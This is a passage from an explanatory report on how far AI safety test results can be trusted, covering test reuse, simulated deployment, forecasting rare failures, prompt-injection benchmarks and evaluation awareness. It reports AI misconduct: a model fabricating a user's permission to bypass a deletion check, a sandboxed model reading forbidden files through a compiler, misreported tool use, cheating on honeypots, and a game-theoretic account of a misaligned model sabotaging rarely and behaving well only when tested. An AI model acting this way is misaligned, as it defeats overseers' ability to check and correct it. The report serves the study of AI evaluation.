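By the same formula, a suite can support δ · e^(pn) candidates before it is exhausted. The table applies this to a suite of 2,000 tests, with a 5% risk of accepting a bad model and testing that stops at the first candidate to pass.

| Tolerated failure rate | Chance that a model at this rate gets a clean pass | Candidates that 2,000 tests can support | Tests needed for 100 candidates |
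|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 in a billion | about 24 million | 760 |
| 0.5% | about 4 in 100,000 | about 1,100 | 1,520 |
| 0.15% | 5% | 1 | 5,100 |
| 0.1% | 14% | none | 7,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | none | 760,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.98% | none | 76 million |

If the limit is 1%, the developer could test a new candidate every minute for 40 years without using up the suite. If it is 0.15%, the developer could test only one candidate. Below that, the suite is too insensitive to test even the first.

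Looking for rare failures exhausts a test set more slowly than the additive bounds suggest. Going from one candidate to 100 multiplies the number of tests needed by only 2.5, and going to 10,000 multiplies it by about four. Lowering the tolerated failure rate by a factor of 100 increases the number far more than reuse does, multiplying it by 100. Rare failures also give the developer less to react to. A model that fails once in 100,000 cases will almost always pass 2,000 tests at the first attempt, so the developer has no reason to try a second candidate.

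### Replaying real conversations

All these figures assume that the tests are a random sample of what the model will meet in deployment. OpenAI tried to come close to that in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about a tool's results.

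After releasing the new model, OpenAI applied the same graders to the model's real conversations and compared the rates with those from the replays. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. A developer can avoid adaptive reuse by drawing new conversations for every candidate, and models find it harder to tell replays from real use than to tell ordinary tests from real use. The conversations came only from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, programming traffic and anything with an attached file, so they weren't a sample of all use.

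For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before its release. They improved their simulation and updated the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

The results didn't support the first hypothesis, that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's failure rates better than assuming the previous model's rates. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, so the previous model's rates were hard to improve on as predictions. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

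To test the second hypothesis, the researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation because they corrected an error in the existing test's forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.006.

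The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of conversations. This threshold comes from the same kind of calculation as the clean-pass bound, applied to about 700,000 conversations. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new types, and added up the chances of missing each one. Requiring ten occurrences instead of one makes the threshold almost four times higher. The audit found no new type, as predicted, but the evidence that it would detect one is limited to a single, fairly common behaviour that it would have caught in an earlier model.

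The forecasts were usually fairly close. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast for GPT-5.4 matched the real rate of 15.9 per 100,000 replies. For extremism, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate was 4.6.

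The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Bad luck in the choice of conversations is a poor explanation, because 100,000 replays should have contained about 35 cases at the real rate.

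A larger sample would not have corrected this error. The clean-pass bound allows for chance in the selection of tests, but not for a test environment that makes failures less likely. A clean pass on 2,000 scenarios would give a bound of 0.15%, but if the environment reduced the failure rate by the same factor, the real rate could be as high as 3%.

Sample size sets a separate limit. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it, and it would take about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces, but they had not yet done so.

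### Failures too rare for an audit

The behavioural audit in the Fable 5.1 system card is much smaller than OpenAI's simulation, but each test is more elaborate. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. In each one, an AI investigator tries to draw out bad behaviour, sometimes over dozens of conversations, and another model scores the results.

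The rule of three can't be used to estimate a deployment failure rate from these results, because Anthropic did not draw the scenarios from real use. It chose situations it considered revealing or dangerous, and it says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

Anthropic's monitoring of the model's use inside the company shows more clearly how rare some failures are. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Attempts like this to get around safety checks appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and plans to launch other AI agents with their permission checks switched off appeared in fewer than 0.001%. A random sample of 4,100 responses would have at least a 66% chance of containing no example of the first behaviour and at least a 96% chance of containing none of the second.

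One of Anthropic's outside partners found another rare failure while testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model didn't hide what it had done or change anything outside the test.

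If the true failure rate was one in the number of trials the partner ran, a repeat of the whole evaluation would have a 37% chance of showing no failures. The partner also searched its earlier results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same evaluation. So a clean pass can mean either that no failure occurred or that nobody noticed one. If graders catch only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests to get the same upper bound on the failure rate.

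Before publishing the system card, Anthropic had one of its models review a draft of the alignment section. The model objected that the draft's list of blind spots left out the audit's thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that the main concern was behaviours so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and called this an inherent limit of behavioural testing. To see a one-in-10-million behaviour ten times, a developer would need about 100 million randomly drawn tests.

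## Can searching for failures make up for too few tests?

A developer who can't run 100 million random tests can look for failures where they are most likely. Most safety suites already work this way. According to Williams and colleagues, the tests developers run before a release are mostly invented scenarios, hand-written prompts, and real prompts picked because they are difficult or dangerous. Such a suite finds more failures per test than a random sample would, but a model's failure rate on the suite doesn't estimate its failure rate in deployment.

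Searching for failures may not show whether the real failure rate is going up or down. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's existing suite of troublesome prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as often as chance. Replaying randomly chosen conversations predicted it in 12.

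### Testing where the failures are

Stratified sampling is the simplest way to test dangerous situations more heavily and still estimate the overall failure rate. The developer divides deployment into kinds of context, called strata, and tests each kind separately. If stratum i makes up a share wᵢ of all use, and the model fails in a fraction pᵢ of the cases there, the overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

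Suppose a model fails only in contexts that make up 0.01% of use, and fails 10% of the time in those contexts. Its overall failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. By the rule of three, random testing needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. About 30 of those trials would come from the dangerous contexts, so a developer who tests those contexts directly needs only about 30 trials for the same chance.

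Reusing the same tests on up to 100 candidates until one passes would also take only 76 tests from the dangerous contexts, compared with 760,000 random tests at this failure rate.

This depends on knowing which contexts are dangerous. Thirty tests in those contexts without a failure show that the model fails there less than about 10% of the time. Since those contexts make up 0.01% of use, they contribute less than one failure per 100,000 cases overall. But the tests don't measure the other 99.99% of use. If the model fails in one of every 10,000 of those cases, the true failure rate is at least ten times what the developer believes, and the developer would need about 30,000 random tests to have a good chance of noticing.

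The weights can also be wrong. If the dangerous contexts make up 0.1% of use instead of 0.01%, the same test results mean ten times as many failures. Weights are especially unreliable when somebody is trying to cause the failures, because an attacker who discovers that a rare context works can make it common. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every AI agent that summarises it.

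### Forecasting from near misses

A developer who doesn't know which contexts are dangerous can still learn more from each test. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also measures how close each query came to causing a failure. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour in question. This probability can be above zero even if every reply so far has been harmless.

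1. Draw a sample of queries from those expected in deployment, and find the elicitation probability q of each one, either by generating many replies or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.
2. Convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
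4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the fraction 1/n. Converting the score at that point back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the fraction of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

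In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries causes the behaviour once in 10⁶ replies, and the worst of 1,000 causes it once in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then cause the behaviour about once in 60 replies. A developer who had sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

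Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

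Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers generated many replies to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the worst queries also had much higher elicitation probabilities, which are easier to measure.

Ten points are few for fitting a line, and they depend on which queries were sampled. In the stratified example above, a random sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none from the dangerous contexts. All ten points would then come from ordinary contexts, and the line would forecast the model's behavior only in those contexts. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the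 model. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, and a developer going from 2,000 scenarios to 10 million conversations would have to extrapolate further.

Later work has kept the approach but hasn't removed these limits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing 309 originals, and uses 30% of them to forecast the worst of the other 70%. A developer would need to extrapolate much further before a release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses search to make 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources and estimates how likely this would be under a reference set of prompts. The estimates vary substantially with the choice of prompts, so a developer who misjudges how people will use a model will also get a poor forecast. *Training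 Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning agents so that their rare failures are easier to forecast.

### Attacks that enter a suite because they worked

In adversarial search, a person or a program keeps varying an input until the model fails. The searcher doesn't need to know the dangerous contexts beforehand. Jones and colleagues note that search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Search also introduces a selection effect that random sampling doesn't have, because testers add an attack to the test suite when it defeats a particular model.

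A competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, shows the size of this effect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan then built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks, leaving out all the failed attempts, and ran it against all the same models. The success rate rose to 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

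Neither set of numbers is a deployment failure rate. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

A model's score also depends on which model the attacks were collected from. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks collected from Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. A strong model can therefore resist every attack collected from a weaker model and still be vulnerable to others.

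Including a model's own failures has the opposite effect. Those 44 attacks make up less than 2% of the benchmark, but at least half of them worked on Opus 4.5 a second time, so they account for roughly a third or more of its failures. The ones that didn't work again suggest that luck also plays a part. An attack that succeeds only once in ten tries can still enter the benchmark if it happens to work when someone submits it.

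### Leaving out the models that were attacked

Anthropic dealt with this problem in its system card for Fable 5.1, which used a newer version of the Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan had chosen 1,804 attacks, in 37 scenarios, that worked on many of the models targeted in its competitions. Those models tend to score worse on the benchmark because participants often tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reported results only for models that no competition had targeted. It had to drop some older models, but it could add nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison.

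A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% for Opus 5 and between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers.

The omission makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that none of the attacks were written for the models that remain. The benchmark measures how well attacks on older models carry over to new ones, whereas someone who wanted to attack Fable 5.1 would develop attacks against it. Developers may have another advantage, because after the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models for research on making models more robust. Training on such attacks could help a new model even if no competition had targeted it, depending on how far the fixes generalise.

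Anthropic's browser test suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on which model it was developed against. Anthropic developed the attacks by testing them on Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on later models. With the extra safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. However, when Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and 20 of the 29 successes were against Opus 4.8. Because Opus 4.8 answered in only 11% of attempts, the attacks succeeded against it about 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Fable 5.1 itself. It's uncertain whether the original target explains the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 may be less robust and the classifiers didn't choose its requests at random.

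### Forty scenarios and a stronger attacker

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its own attempts. Gray Swan trained one version on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario. It later trained a stronger version for the same scenarios, and Anthropic published the results of both. The figures below are for models that reason before answering, tested without the additional safeguard that scans incoming content for injected instructions.

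| Model tested | Old attacker: successful attempts | Old attacker: scenarios broken | New attacker: successful attempts | New attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 against the old attacker, but did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the new one. Sonnet 5 still ranked first, but its failure rate rose about 65-fold. The old results were already cause for concern, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one success, and the old attacker had found one against Opus 5 in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

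These jumps probably reflect both a stronger attacker and a decline in how well the old attacks worked. The new attacker trained for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks, so it would probably have achieved higher success rates even on models that nobody had tested before. To separate the two effects, Gray Swan would have to retrain an attacker of the old strength against recent models.

The fallback to older models also complicates the comparison. Under the old attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in the test of Fable 5.1 and 57% in the test of Opus 5, but none in the test of Sonnet 5. Under the new attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack in that test was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without failing. However, the classifier decided which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted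 the most dangerous ones, which weakens this evidence. Opus 5 and Fable 5 did fail on requests they answered themselves.

Anthropic regards the new test as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. They usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice them.

### How long a suite built by search lasts

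Fresh items from the same population would restore an overused test suite and keep new scores comparable with old ones. But a developer who renews the suite by searching for failures gets items from a different population, made up of those that recent models fail.

This does help a suite keep finding failures. In Gray Swan's competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Suites also clearly need renewing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. By September, the new version of Shade succeeded in 87% of its attempts in the Fable 5 test. The two tests differ in many ways, but the second result would have been hard to predict from the first.

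A stronger attacker doesn't always make a suite better at telling models apart. The old version of the Shade attacker broke 7 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and 27 for Opus 5, so the number of broken scenarios separated the two models. The new version broke at least 36 scenarios for every model. When nearly every model fails nearly every scenario, that number is almost as uninformative as when they all pass.

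Renewing a test also makes its results harder to compare over time. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 3% to 91% because the attacker changed, but anyone who saw only the latest figure for each release could mistake this for a sharp decline in safety. Anthropic avoided the problem by running both attackers on the same four models. Dziemian and colleagues plan to renew their benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. To show whether models are becoming more robust, they would need to run the old and new scenarios on some of the same models each time.

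Even on first use, passing every test in a suite built by searching for failures doesn't support the 3/n bound. It shows only that a particular attacker, with a given amount of training and number of attempts, found no failure. A better attacker can make that result obsolete even if the developer has run the suite only once. The bounds for adaptive reuse can't be used to predict how soon this will happen, because they don't account for better attackers.

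## What changes when the model can tell it is being tested?

A clean pass can also mislead if the model behaves better in tests than in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, whether or not it says so or behaves differently. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The cars would have kept passing however many times the same test was repeated.

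### Two failure rates

The theorems still hold when a model can tell it is being tested. Its weights stay fixed during testing, so it remains a fixed function of its input, and its results on 2,000 randomly drawn scenarios still show how it would do on other scenarios of the same kind. But a model that behaves differently in tests breaks the assumption that tests and deployment cases come from one population, so passing every test bounds only its failure rate in tests.

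When a model can tell it is being tested, fresh tests help only if they lack whatever gave the old ones away. For example, every scenario in a suite might leave a password in plain view, which rarely happens in ordinary work. A model that behaves well whenever it sees such a password would pass 2,000 of these scenarios, and then another 2,000. The second clean pass would halve the upper bound on its failure rate in such scenarios, from 0.15% to 0.075%, but its failure rate in deployment would still be unknown.

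### What a recognised test is worth

Suppose the model recognises a share q of the tests and behaves well in all of those. It handles the rest exactly as it would handle deployment cases, with failure rate p. It then fails a randomly chosen test with probability (1 − q)p, and it gets through n tests without a failure with probability

(1 − (1 − q)p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n(1−q)p).

This is the probability for n(1 − q) tests that the model doesn't recognise. The recognised tests add no evidence, because the model would pass them whatever its failure rate in deployment. The table applies the formula to a model that passes all 2,000 tests, with 95% confidence.

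| Share of tests recognised (q) | Tests the suite is worth | Bound on the deployment failure rate | Tests needed for a bound of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 1.5% | 20,000 |
| 99% | 20 | 14% | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 78% | 2 million |

A model's ability to recognise tests can weaken a test suite far more than reusing the suite does. Testing 100 candidates instead of one requires 2.5 times as many tests, while testing a model that recognises 99% of tests requires 100 times as many. With a limit of 1%, the suite of 2,000 scenarios could support about 24 million candidates if none of them recognised any tests. At 99% recognition, it can't support even one. To support one, the model must recognise no more than about 85% of the scenarios. Above that level, the suite would have missed the failures even on its first use, so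 the problem is the suite's insensitivity rather than exhaustion from reuse.

q is the share of failures that disappear because the model recognizes the test, so a developer can't find it by counting how many transcripts a detector labels as tests. The detector might label every transcript correctly while the tested model never considers whether it is being tested, or considers it and behaves as it would have anyway. In either case q is zero and all 2,000 tests count. If a model fails 1% of the time in deployment and 0.2% of the time in tests of equal difficulty, then 1 − q is the ratio of the test rate to the deployment rate, 0.2, and the 2,000 tests count as 400. The ratio can also exceed one, because some models do worse in tests.

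### Three measurements of one model

Different measures of awareness give very different numbers for the same model. Williams and colleagues simulated deployment by replaying real conversations, and they measured awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had one monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another look for "metagaming" (reasoning about the process that oversees or grades the model).

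| Source of the transcripts | Detector labelled it a test | Model stated that it was in an alignment test | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

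(Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't share, and reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored.)

If q were the detector's figure for the scheming tests, 2,000 such tests would be worth less than a single one, and if it were the figure for stated awareness, they would be worth about 1,460, but neither figure is q. The detector read finished transcripts and had to answer a direct question about them. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Its near-perfect score shows that a model that tries can easily tell ordinary tests from real use, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was trying to do so during the task. The figure for stated awareness could be too low, because a model may not write down everything it has recognised, or too high, because a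 model can mention a test without changing its behaviour.

The replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. Their q is unknown, but it's probably much lower than for the hand-built tests.

### Recognising the format

Smaller models also rely on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to tell test conversations from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Of these models, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. People scored 0.819 in an earlier study.

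Training models to follow instructions raised their scores more than making them larger did. Within a family of models, the versions with this training scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than those without it, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

Nayan and colleagues then used 5,733 prompts in which both the tests and the real requests included some written like a benchmark and some written casually, so models could no longer tell them apart by format. The best score fell to 0.622. Two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 dropped to about 0.5, so they had probably been detecting only the format.

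This suggests that a developer could reduce recognition by making tests look less like tests. However, the model's internal activations may still distinguish tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of small models. The probes still separated tests from real use almost perfectly after rewording had reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers to below chance.

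### Awareness that the model doesn't state

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what models represent internally with what they write. In six open models of 7 billion to 49 billion parameters, a probe could separate test prompts from real conversations, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness that it was a test. Prompts that the probe rated as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to make the model mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and mostly no stronger than for a random direction in the activations.

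A developer who reads only the model's reasoning could therefore miss most of its awareness of being tested. The probe could also have picked up a difference in subject or style unrelated to testing, because the tests were school mathematics problems and other benchmark questions while the real conversations came from ordinary users. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the test side of the probe, the model usually mentioned testing more often, so the probe had found something connected to the idea of testing.

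Anthropic used a different tool on Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The tool translates internal activations into short plain-language descriptions. In one scenario, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had come to depend on it. It behaved well and nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the translated activations described the conversation as a synthetic exercise that someone was scoring. The analysis can't show how common such awareness is, because monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning and the activations came from an early version of the model.

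A later system card gives a rate. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's investigators found that awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This rate is closer to q than a detector's verdict, because it includes only awareness that affected what the model did. But cheema objects that the card doesn't report the direction or size of the effect. If awareness turned a failure into good behaviour in every one of the Mythos 5.2 cases, q would be 43%, and 2,000 tests would still count as 1,140. The bound would rise only from 0.15% to 0.26%.

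That calculation assumes that the model recognises every kind of test equally often. If it recognised every blackmail scenario and few of the others, its average recognition rate could be low, but the suite still wouldn't show whether it would blackmail someone when it didn't think it was being tested. Something similar happened with Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of a suite that tested for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The suite consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, and the model often said it was being tested in all three. Anthropic therefore expected it to recognise the other variants too, even when it didn't say so.

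Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had stated its awareness of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. That was a reasonable response to a clean result, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the tests. A failure would still have been informative, because it would have shown that the model misbehaves even when it believes it is being watched.

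### Does recognition change what the model does?

A model that can tell it is being tested often behaves much the same. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects". The analysis of Mythos 5.1 also found cases in which the model privately treated a situation as a fake opportunity to do something unauthorised and then did it, so the test caught the failure even though the model had recognised the test.

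Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's audit separately measures how often models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their surroundings aren't real. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less often than Mythos 5. If a model with this tendency recognised a test, the result would overstate how dangerous the model usually is. But the model would be dangerous in deployment whenever it mistook real use for a test.

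*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in tests and in real use. Each test gave an agent a long task in which it met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real work, the reverse of what the n(1 − q) formula assumes. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

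Other experiments also suggest that what the model thinks a test is for matters more than whether it recognizes the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) generated 500 replies from the open model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made the model mention testing most often. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it thought someone was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought someone was testing its safety. A gap of 32 points remained when Zhuang and Aranguri compared replies to the same request, so differences between the requests don't fully explain the result.

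Even for these requests, the overall effect on a suite would be small. The model complied in about 55% of all its replies and in 65% of those that didn't mention a test. If awareness caused the whole difference, 2,000 tests would be worth about 1,700. The true effect could be larger, because the model might have recognized some tests without mentioning them.

The comparison also depends on what the model would otherwise believe. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models a set of harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Adding to the prompt that a grader would assess the reply lowered compliance to 13.2%, and adding instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. A model that behaved well only for graders should have complied more when told that the situation was real. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious.

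*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers identified internal features that had become more active during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content, and suppressed some of them. When they suppressed certain features, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more. Part of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on a sense that the situation was artificial, although suppressing a feature can also have side effects.

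The other result concerns Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as tentative, using a honeypot, a task that offers the model an easy way to cheat. When an extra line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the rate with the line divided by the rate without it is taken as an estimate of 1 − q, 2,000 tests with such a line would count as about 1,860 for Fable 5.1 and about 410 for Fable 5.2.

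These are estimates from a single task, and in a real suite nobody tells the model it is being tested. But Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, and peralice judges that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A suite made only of honeypots would probably exaggerate the difference between the two models.

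### When the model acts strategically

The formula treats recognition as fixed. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to ask what happens if a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, adapts its behaviour to the existence of the test. In their example, a developer runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it if every result is clean, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance the model is misaligned.

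Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned. If a misaligned model would insert a security flaw into 1% of its work, whether or not it was being tested, then finding no flaws in testing would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model could recognise every test, it could behave well in all of them and insert flaws only after release. Finding no flaws in testing would then leave the developer's estimate at 50%.

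The calculation is different for a misaligned model that can't tell tests from deployment at all. Frequent sabotage would expose it during testing, but rare sabotage would achieve little after release. Suppose the model gains one unit from each flaw in deployment and nothing from honest work. Its expected gain from a sabotage rate p is then proportional to

p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is highest when p is 1 in 1,001. At that rate the model has a 37% chance of passing, and it would then insert about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%, but the rule of three still works. It bounds the failure rate for 1,000 clean tests at 0.3%, about three times the rate that this model would choose.

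Small differences between tests and deployment can undo that protection. If 1% of real tasks contain something that never appears in a test, such as a live payment that no tester could have faked, a misaligned model could insert a flaw only when it saw such a sign. It would pass any number of tests and still insert about 100 flaws in 10,000 uses. Although this model would never recognise a test as a test, q in the formula would have to be 100%, because none of its deployment failures could occur in testing.

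The opposite case is less serious. If tests often contain signs that they are tests, but deployment never contains signs that it is deployment, a task with no signs either way is more likely to be real. A misaligned model has its best opportunity on such tasks, so tests without these signs will catch it, and running more of them helps. A developer therefore needs to know whether the model can recognise both tests and deployment, but the measurements above mostly concern tests.

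We can treat a model as strategic without assuming it has desires or plans. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers measured replication rates in test episodes and tried to keep them low. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. Selection alone produced the same result as deception, without any organism reasoning about the test.

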